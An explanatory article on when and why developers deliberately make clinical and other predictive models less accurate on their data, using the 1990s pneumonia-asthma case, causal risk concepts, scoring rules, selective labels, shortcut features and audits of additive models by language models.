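# Deliberately making a model less accurate on its data to make its decisions safer

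## What does it mean to make a model less accurate on purpose?

A predictive model uses facts about a case, such as a patient's age, temperature and medical history, to estimate how likely an outcome is. Developers normally test models on cases that were not used to build them and choose the one that predicts those cases best. Sometimes they then alter that model in a way that makes it predict the same cases slightly worse, because it contains a pattern that is true of the records but would lead to bad decisions if anyone acted on it.

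In the standard example, from a 1990s project, a computer program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Researchers well outside medicine still retell it, as in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. Hospital treatment cost an estimated $7,517 per patient in 1994, compared with at most $421 for treatment at home, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). Hospitals are also dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and send the rest home.

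The main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) used it to train a rule learner, a program that searches for rules of the form "if the patient has these features, predict low risk". One such rule predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen reading was above 47.5.

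Everyone in this dataset was a hospital patient, which the researchers knew was a weakness. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight kinds of model on the same patients. They stated that the project had to assume that patients with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have made this assumption unnecessary, but they thought such a trial would be unethical.

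Asthma was a likely exception to that assumption. The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, describes the team's discussion of the rule with the project's doctors in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably paid more attention to their breathing, sought help sooner and went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care. On this account, their care was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

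The sources differ in how firmly they state this explanation. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states, without the doctors' hedging, that asthma patients usually went directly to intensive care. Neither account gives the number who did. The project's 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but do not print the asthma rule, so the story rests largely on Caruana's later recollection and on his group finding the same pattern again when it reanalysed the data.

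### Giving up the most accurate model

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. A trained network is a large table of numerical weights, and it is hard to tell from the weights what the network has learned. The team decided that using one on real patients was too risky. If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks almost certainly had too.

The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the networks. Caruana and colleagues mention several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthma patients or deleting the asthma input. The team worried that the networks might have learned other patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment and did well, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending pregnant women home, without anyone knowing why.

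The project therefore went forward with logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a weight a person can read. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but people could see the negative weight and easily change it. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) also used logistic regression, with data from the same 14,199 inpatients, to build a rule that sorts patients into five classes by their risk of death within 30 days.

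The usual measure of how much accuracy the team gave up is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures most often cited for this case are 0.86 for a neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, which would be a large loss of accuracy.

Those figures come from a different, smaller dataset and overstate the gap. In the 2005 paper, Cooper and colleagues studied 2,287 patients, some of whom had stayed at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some intensive care admissions. Their logistic regression model scored 0.828 when they trained it on 1,200 patients but only 0.774 when they used all 1,601 available for training. They suspected that the way they chose its inputs caused the drop. The rule learner, which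 produced 35 readable rules, scored 0.851. On the 14,199 inpatients, the neural network outscored logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### The same pattern twenty years later

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with an additive model, which makes a prediction by adding up separate contributions from single inputs and sometimes from a few pairs of inputs. Theirs used 46 inputs and ten pairs. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and a person could still inspect each contribution as a graph. In the asthma graph, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as the rule learner had also found.

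Two other graphs showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowering predicted risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, reached care earlier and received more aggressive treatment, and they proposed removing or editing both contributions if further investigation confirmed it. Caruana later added heart disease to the list of suspicious factors.

The case for chest pain is the weaker of the two. Cooper and colleagues, describing the same dataset in 1997, list the variable as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing. This can be a symptom of the pneumonia itself, so doctors were not necessarily already watching the patients who had it. The pain might indicate a milder kind of infection or bring people to hospital sooner, but the graph alone doesn't show which.

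The whole case rests on reasoning about mechanism, from how hospitals seem to have treated asthma patients to what would happen if a model kept such patients out of hospital. The team never used the neural network on patients, so there is no record of it harming anyone. The 2015 paper reports neither a trial of an edited model nor its AUC. The argument also depends on asthma making untreated pneumonia more dangerous, a medical claim that needs its own evidence. The closest study to such a trial, cited by Cooper and colleagues in 2005, involved 1,743 pneumonia patients and found that giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. That supports using a model in admission decisions but doesn't show whether correcting one helps.

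### Measuring accuracy

Training data are the cases a model learns from. Held-out test data are cases that developers set aside and use only to score the model. The main pneumonia dataset had 9,847 training patients and 4,352 test patients. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model predicts held-out cases from the same source as its training data, by whatever measure the developers choose.

The test patients came from the same hospitals, in the same years, as the training patients. If asthma patients received unusually good care, the effect is present in both groups, and a model that has learned the asthma pattern scores higher on the test because of it. Testing on more patients of the same kind would not expose the problem.

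AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks people, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities themselves match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death each, about ten of them should die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when a doctor has to act on the predicted risk.

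Log loss is the average, over all cases, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are penalized heavily. If a patient dies, that patient adds 0.22 to the total before averaging if the model had put the risk of death at 80%, and 2.30 if it had put the risk at 10%.

Additive models and logistic regression do their sums in log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

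log(p / (1 − p)),

using natural logarithms. A risk of 10%, which is close to the death rate in the pneumonia data, is −2.197 on this scale. A contribution of +1 from some input moves the patient to −1.197, which is a risk of about 23%. Working in log-odds lets a model add up any number of contributions and still end with a probability between 0 and 1.

To make a decision from these quantities, a user needs a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which someone takes an action such as admitting the patient. A clinician on the 2005 study judged that thresholds between 1% and 5% were relevant to pneumonia. Cooper and colleagues examined one threshold near the bottom of that range. The neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had sent home 280. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome, so using the network appeared to send more people home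 without additional harm. But 132 of the network's 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the comparison holds only if they would have done equally well without that treatment.

### What counts as a departure

A faithful association is a pattern a model has learned that really holds in the data. A departure is a deliberate change that makes the model disagree with a faithful association, in the hope of improving a decision. A departure will probably lower the model's benchmark score, because the held-out cases contain the pattern too.

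In an invented example, 100 asthma patients come into hospital and five die. A model that gives each patient a 5% risk is well calibrated, with a log loss of 0.199. Suppose a developer raises the prediction to 15%, believing that this is closer to the risk these patients would run at home. On the hospital's own records, the predicted risk is now three times the actual death rate, and the log loss rises to 0.249. AUC is likely to fall as well, since the model now ranks asthma patients above some people who were more likely to die. Nothing in the records supports the change, so the developer has to justify it with other evidence, such as medical knowledge or a trial.

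Developers also make changes that look similar but need less defence, such as removing noise. In the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk of death appeared to drop above the age of 100. Very few patients were that old, and the researchers suspected that the model had fitted noise in the sample. If so, flattening the curve there should not make predictions for new patients worse, and may improve them. But the researchers noted that people who live past 100 may be unusually hardy, in which case the drop would be real and flattening it would make predictions worse.

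Correcting errors and oddities in the data is different from making a model less accurate on purpose. The heart rate graph from the same model had a strange shape because the database used zero for any reading that was normal or missing. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Replacing the zeros with real measurements would bring the model closer to the facts about the patients, whereas a deliberate departure moves it away from one.

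Moving a decision threshold can also make a model look much less accurate without being a departure. Ambrosino and colleagues retrained their rule learner with increasing penalties for labeling a patient low risk when that patient then died. This serves the same purpose as moving a threshold, though the learner has to build new rules each time. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, 89.9% of its classifications were correct. When a missed death counted 30 times as much as a false alarm, only 44.6% were. But 99.0% of its low-risk predictions were now correct, up from 90.2%, because it labeled about a third of patients low risk instead of nearly all of them.

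That was a sensible trade, and it didn't involve overriding the data on who was at risk. But it would have done little to protect patients with asthma. A stricter threshold sends fewer people home, but if a model ranks asthma patients' risk too low, they will still be among the first sent home.

Whether an association that is true in the data needs correcting depends on how the model will be used. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned perhaps half a dozen things that are "statistically true in the data" but wrong for the intended purpose. The number is his expert impression, not a survey result. Caruana's 2017 abstract gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict deaths in order to set prices and reserves. The insurer's customers with asthma will go on receiving prompt treatment, so a model that rates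 them as low risk will give the company better financial forecasts than an edited model would.

The insurer needs the historical risk, the chance of death under the care that similar people in the data received. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs the untreated risk, here the chance of death without hospital care. The two may be close for most patients with mild pneumonia but far apart for a patient with asthma. All 14,199 records come from people in hospital, so they contain direct evidence only about the historical risk.

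## Why can the most accurate model recommend the worst decision?

Where the historical risk and the untreated risk differ widely, a model can match the records exactly and still point to the wrong choice.

### Historical risk, untreated risk and the effect of treatment

Statisticians describe this gap with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each possible decision. The notation below follows *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019). The paper's main example is a child welfare hotline where workers decide which calls to investigate.

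In the pneumonia example, X is the patient information given to the model, T is the decision (1 for hospital care, 0 for staying at home), and Y is the recorded outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not). Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y¹ in hospital and Y⁰ at home, but the record contains only the one for the care the patient received. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among patients with the same X. Because Y is either 0 or 1, this average is their probability of death.

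- The historical risk is E[Y | X], the death rate among similar patients under the care they received.
- The untreated risk is E[Y⁰ | X], the death rate if all of them had stayed at home.
- The treatment effect is E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X], the change in the death rate that hospital care brings about. It is negative when care saves lives.

Because Y equals Y¹ for treated patients and Y⁰ for everyone else, the gap between the first two quantities is

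E[Y | X] − E[Y⁰ | X] = π(X) × E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X, T = 1],

where π(X) is the share of similar patients who received treatment. In words, the gap is the treated share multiplied by the average effect on those treated. It vanishes if nobody received treatment or if treatment did nothing. It is widest where doctors treated nearly everyone and the treatment worked well, which is what the pneumonia team's doctors suspected about asthma.

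Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], and testing compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes Y. Coston and colleagues point out that such a model will underestimate the untreated risk of people who responded well to treatment. A model that predicted the untreated risk correctly would look inaccurate on the same test, because its predictions for those people would be far above their recorded outcomes.

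Even knowing patients' risk without treatment is not always enough to decide whom to treat. A hospital bed helps a patient whose risk would fall from 10% to 2%, but not one with a 40% risk that no treatment can lower. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore contrasts choosing people by predicted risk with choosing them by the estimated effect of the intervention.

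*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which an accurate model leads to harmful decisions. A cancer center wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumor growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumors do die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited most. Those patients then die even sooner, and the model ranks patients by survival at least as accurately as before.

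### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 have asthma. Every asthma patient received intensive care and 5% of them died, but 20% would have died at home. The hospital now adopts a model and sends home anyone whose predicted risk of death is under 8%.

A perfectly accurate model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients. When the next 1,000 similar patients arrive, the hospital sends the 100 with asthma home because of this prediction, and about 20 of them die, compared with five under the old arrangement. A prediction of 20% would have kept them in hospital, even though it is four times the death rate in the records.

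In this example, the model's advice is bad because past care was good. Suppose doctors had given intensive care to only 80% of the asthma patients, with the same benefit, and left the others at home. The historical risk would have been 20% − 0.8 × 15%, or 8%, just high enough for the model to recommend admission. If doctors had treated more than 80%, the model would have recommended sending all the asthma patients home.

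### What a departure costs in log loss

If the true chance of an outcome is p and the model predicts q, the expected log loss for one patient is

L(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

For the asthma patients in the hospital's records, p is 0.05. Predicting 0.05 gives an expected log loss of 0.199, and the safer prediction of 0.20 gives 0.292, an increase of about 0.094. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the increase is 0.009.

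The general cost of moving a correct probability p to some other value q is

L(p, q) − L(p, p) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, because the slope of L(p, q) as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at q = p. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, call a score with this property strictly proper.

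Moving a prediction away from the true historical risk, in either direction and for any reason, therefore raises the expected log loss on data from the same source. On a small test set, the changed prediction can still score better by chance. In the invented hospital, predicting 20% would score better than predicting 5% if 12 or more of the 100 asthma patients died, which would occur in fewer than one sample in 200. The rule also applies only if p is the true historical risk. If the model had estimated that risk badly, changing its prediction could bring it closer to the true risk and lower the loss.

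The same formula gives the opposite result for outcomes at home, where p is 0.20. Predicting 5% there gives a loss per patient 0.140 higher than predicting 20%. The hospital can't make this comparison, because none of its asthma patients stayed at home.

### Why AUC and plain accuracy may not fall

A departure can leave other measures unchanged. Suppose 600 of the remaining patients in the invented hospital have a 2% risk of death and 300 have a 12% risk, and the model predicts both risks correctly. The table compares three predictions for the asthma patients. Log loss, AUC and accuracy are expected scores on the old records, and the deaths are those expected among the next 100 asthma patients. Accuracy is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, where the model predicts death for anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

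| Prediction for asthma patients | Decision | Deaths among them | Log loss, all patients | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Home | 20 | 0.189 | 0.718 | 94.7% |
| 10% | Hospital | 5 | 0.190 | 0.718 | 94.7% |
| 20% | Hospital | 5 | 0.198 | 0.676 | 94.7% |

Accuracy stays the same throughout because no prediction crosses 50%. At a predicted risk of 10%, the asthma patients still rank between the 2% and 12% groups, so AUC doesn't change either, even though the decision for all 100 of them does. At 20%, they rank above the 12% group, whose members died more often in the records than the asthma patients did, so AUC falls.

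Deliberately making a model less accurate can't be expected to raise its AUC on data from the same source. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* proves that no scoring function has a better ranking curve than the true probability of the outcome, and that any change preserving the order leaves the curve unchanged. Many wrong sets of probabilities therefore share the best possible AUC, so AUC is not strictly proper. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, discuss the distinction between ranking outcomes well and giving correct probabilities for a wide range of measures.

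An unchanged AUC is therefore weak evidence that an edit made little difference, and it doesn't show that the new prediction is right. In this example, the new prediction of 10% is half the untreated risk, and it protects asthma patients only while the hospital's threshold stays at or below 10%.

### Past treatment can hide a risk

Asthma in pneumonia is an example of a common problem in medical prediction. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) says that models that ignore treatment predict risk "under current care". Its more recent example is QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when deciding whether to prescribe statins. QRISK3's developers did not account for people who started statins during the follow-up period. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took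 the drug the doctor is considering withholding. The paper does not estimate how many patients this affects.

The same prediction can support opposite decisions. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data received very little treatment, the doctor has reason to try a stronger treatment. If they received the heaviest treatment available, the same prediction is a reason to stop and offer palliative care.

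Adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't necessarily help. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a cardiovascular model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one profile of a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gave a five-year risk of 11%. When they changed only the medication input to "no", the predicted risk fell to 8%. This doesn't show that she would be safer without the drug, because doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk by itself and which the model did not include.

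Restricting the data to people with the same treatment has a similar weakness, since doctors chose who received it. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to start a treatment requires knowing the patient's risk if they did not receive it. Estimating that risk from records requires further assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

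### The recorded outcome can be the wrong one

A model may also accurately predict an outcome that is a poor substitute for what the user cares about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as support from dedicated nurses. The tool scores patients by predicting their medical costs for the coming year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment in its extra-help program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

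The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

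The two findings are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The tool did not use race as an input, but its accurate cost forecasts still reproduced this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, this raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

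They also trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different outcomes, including costs and active chronic conditions. The conditions model was worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. The 3% of held-out patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of active chronic conditions, while the conditions model's top 3% accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's top 3% and 26.7% of the conditions model's.

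That comparison was possible because the hospital had recorded both costs and illnesses. The researchers could choose a better outcome and measure how well a model predicted it, whereas the pneumonia team had no record of how its inpatients would have done at home. The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers instead predicted an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

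*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes that the cost model would have passed an ordinary check of predictive validity. The program is meant for the patients it can help most. Counting chronic conditions is an improvement, but it still assumes that these are the patients with the most illnesses, which the study did not test.

### A shortcut can fail where it matters most

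A shortcut is an input that predicts the outcome in the data but will not predict it, or should not be relied on, when people use the model. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found one in a neural network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let out the air trapped around the lung. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray and strongly suggests that the patient has, or recently had, a collapsed lung.

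It is also a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. The network came from a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays, and a radiologist in the group marked which of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. About 80% did. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. (If all three figures used the same comparison images, the overall score would be about 0.91, so they probably did not.)

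A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The network therefore did worst on the patients an alarm could help, and its overall score hid this because most of the cases had drains. An X-ray with a drain usually does show a collapsed lung, so the drain, unlike the asthma pattern, does not make anyone's prediction wrong. But a high score for spotting treated patients is little evidence that the network can spot untreated ones.

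Avoiding this shortcut need not make a model less accurate, because an X-ray also shows the collapsed lung itself. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that first outlines the lungs and then examines the patches most likely to show a collapse. It performed about equally well on X-rays with and without chest drains, and achieved the best results at the time on a public benchmark.

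### Some outcomes were never recorded

Earlier decisions can also leave gaps in the data. Liu and colleagues cite a figure that more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk assessment tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. But developers can observe these outcomes only for defendants whom a judge released, since someone held in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

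Researchers call this problem selective labels. The term comes from 2017 work on machine learning, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to the 1980s. That problem, called verification bias, arises when only some patients receive the test that would settle their diagnosis. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from the effect of treatment on outcomes. A treated asthma patient's hospital record contains the outcome under treatment, while a jailed defendant's record contains no relevant outcome.

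Suppose, in another invented case, that judges release half of the defendants with a certain criminal record, choosing those who have family support. Of those released, 10% miss their court date. Of those jailed, 30% would have missed theirs. The court's files don't record family support, so a model learns a risk of 10% for everyone with that record, which is accurate for the defendants in the data. If the court then uses the model to release the whole group, 20% will miss their date. Testing the model on held-out cases doesn't reveal the error, because those cases also come only from defendants whom judges released.

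*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) highlights this complication, in which the judge knows something the data do not show. Recording more information would help in some cases but not all. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything relevant. Those corrections typically give extra weight to the released defendants who most resemble the jailed ones, but if judges always jail a certain kind of defendant, the data contain no similar released defendants to weight.

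The pneumonia data also have this gap, because they don't include patients whom doctors had judged well enough to stay at home.

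## How are harmful but accurate patterns found?

To find a harmful pattern that is true of the data, developers have to examine what the model has learned, or test it on cases that its data source doesn't supply. They won't find the pattern by looking for cases where the model scores badly, because the pattern improves the score. Breaking the results down by group doesn't help either. In the invented hospital, the accurate model's predictions for asthma patients look perfect.

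*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) gives an example from cancer care. The researchers trained small neural networks to check requests for radiotherapy plans and send impossible ones to a physicist. One rule protected the jawbone and another capped the highest dose in the target area. In the training data for four of the networks, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke the dose cap, so a network could ignore the jaw and still give the right answer. The researchers then generated requests that broke only the jaw rule, which an ordinary held-out set would not have contained. All four networks missed every one of these requests, but handled every other kind in the test set correctly.

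### Reading an additive model's graphs

Additive models are the easiest kind to examine. Researchers call the curve or table that gives one input's contribution its shape function.

Much of the research on finding these patterns uses the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model built from decision trees. Training starts with the overall log-odds of the outcome. It then fits a very small tree to one input, adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the model, and moves on to the next input, cycling through all the inputs up to several thousand times. The trees for each input add up to its shape function. Because each tree divides the input into intervals, the graph of this function is a series of steps and can jump suddenly.

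Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, which can produce abrupt drops or humps in the curves. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues described these patterns in *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022) and in a revised account, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025). Suppose the untreated risk rises smoothly with some blood measurement, and everyone above a threshold receives an effective treatment. The recorded death rate will rise until the threshold and then drop abruptly. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is spread out and the curve has a hump, with moderately ill patients dying more often than severely ill ones.

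The researchers automated the search for jumps and humps. To test a jump, they replace it with a straight line and compare how well the two versions fit the recorded outcomes. To find a hump, they look for points where the slope changes from rising to falling. They ignore U-shaped curves because many measurements have a healthy middle range and are dangerous at both ends.

Applying this method to the pneumonia data from the 1980s revealed that the risk of death rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) fell below 80. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Levels above 5 milligrams per deciliter indicate serious kidney trouble, but they were associated with better survival. The familiar effects of existing illnesses also appeared again. After adjustment for the other inputs, the odds of death were 20% lower for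 patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, 20% lower odds mean a risk of about 8.2%.

Missing values can also produce a misleading pattern. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found one in a model trained on intensive care records. ("GAM" means generalized additive model.) One input measured how well oxygen passes from a patient's lungs into the blood. Staff usually didn't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. The model therefore learned a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. That pattern is accurate for the database, where 332 mostly means that staff saw no need to run the test, but it would be wrong for a patient whose measured value was 332.

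### Equally accurate models can show different patterns

A pattern in a shape function may come from the fitting method rather than the data. Chang and colleagues fitted additive models to ten datasets with nine algorithms. The four best general-purpose methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, yet their shape functions could differ substantially.

One task was to predict which of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. A model made of smooth curves, called splines, showed a strong effect of race. A tree-based model that updated the most informative input at each step showed almost none, though the two performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745. The second model may still have used information about race, because an algorithm that favors a few strong inputs can pick it up through a proxy, an input correlated with race. Someone checking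 only the race graph would then find nothing to correct. The standard Explainable Boosting Machine cycles through all the inputs in turn, which makes weaker effects more visible, and it did show an effect of race in this case.

Smooth curves can also miss sudden changes. The spline model in the intensive care study couldn't represent the drop at 332, and it underestimated the risk of patients with nearby values. Tree-based models can show sudden changes that aren't real. On the real data, the tree-based model showed dips in risk near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to treatment thresholds. But when they replaced the recorded deaths with simulated ones based on a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A dip at a round number is therefore worth investigating, but it is poor evidence of a treatment effect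 by itself.

Methods with similar AUCs can differ in how trustworthy their graphs are. On the pneumonia data, splines scored 0.852 and the Explainable Boosting Machine 0.853. Chang and colleagues then simulated outcomes from five known sets of curves and measured how closely each method recovered them, on a scale where the worst method scored 0 and the best 100. In their least favorable simulation, splines scored 3.6 and the Explainable Boosting Machine 40.0. A sensible precaution is to fit several kinds of model and see which patterns persist across them. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the effects of asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease did.

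Counting the cases behind a suspicious part of a curve can also help. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, modeled which sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, slid sideways in the 2011 earthquake. Their model gave a lower risk to sites where groundwater lay less than 0.7 meters down, although shallow groundwater should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and two of them had slid, compared with about nine expected at the average rate for the whole dataset. The researchers suspected that something they hadn't recorded, such as soil type, had protected these sites. If so, the association was real for those 21 sites but is a poor guide to the effect of shallow groundwater elsewhere.

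### Asking a language model to read the graphs

A large model may have hundreds of graphs, and noticing that one of them is medically odd takes expert knowledge. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for part of this work. They converted each shape function into a text list of intervals and values, gave GPT-4 one graph at a time and asked it to report anything surprising. Statistical tests like those for jumps and humps find only shapes that someone has defined in advance. A language model can search more widely, but it doesn't control the rate of false discoveries as the tests do.

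*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on some of the basic skills involved. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It recognized 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but also put nine of 50 other curves in that category, most of which nearly fit. When the researchers swapped the male and female values in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called the result counterintuitive, so it wasn't simply repeating what it knew about the disaster.

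In the pneumonia model, GPT-4 identified the drop in risk at high creatinine levels. It suggested that there were too few patients with such high values, or that those patients received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. Bordt and colleagues recommend treating such answers as hypotheses for experts to check.

An example in the 2023 paper shows why the checking matters. Asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found that this age contributed 0.29 to the log-odds and converted that directly to a 57.2% risk of death. This is wrong, though the paper calls it correct, because the contribution must first be added to the risk model's baseline. About 11% of the patients died, and adding 0.29 to the log-odds of 11% gives a risk of roughly 14%.

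### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how often a language model finds a fault that is known to be there and whether the surprises it reports hold for new patients. Neither of those earlier papers tested either question. Liu and Yang used the International Stroke Trial, which had enrolled 19,435 patients, and trained eight models on the 11,749 who joined before April 1995. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, Explainable Boosting Machine, another tree-based method and neural network) to predict each of two outcomes (death, and death or dependency on others).

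The researchers made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

- The first copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, by 1.0 in log-odds.
- The second reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness.
- The third had a sudden step of 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

With the eight clean originals, this gave 32 models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each one three times. It could examine them only by writing code that sent them invented patients and returned their predictions. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws.

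Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures involved the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the smallest effect they chose. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the result is effectively based on 24 tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but it was written to look for the kinds of flaw that had been planted and was given a list of established risk factors, whereas Astra had to use its own medical knowledge.

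The researchers added these flaws to finished models, so many of them, unlike the asthma pattern, would have shown up as errors on patients with recorded outcomes. The test measures how well Astra recognizes implausible behavior, which is also how someone would have to recognize the asthma pattern. It doesn't measure how often Astra finds faults that the data support.

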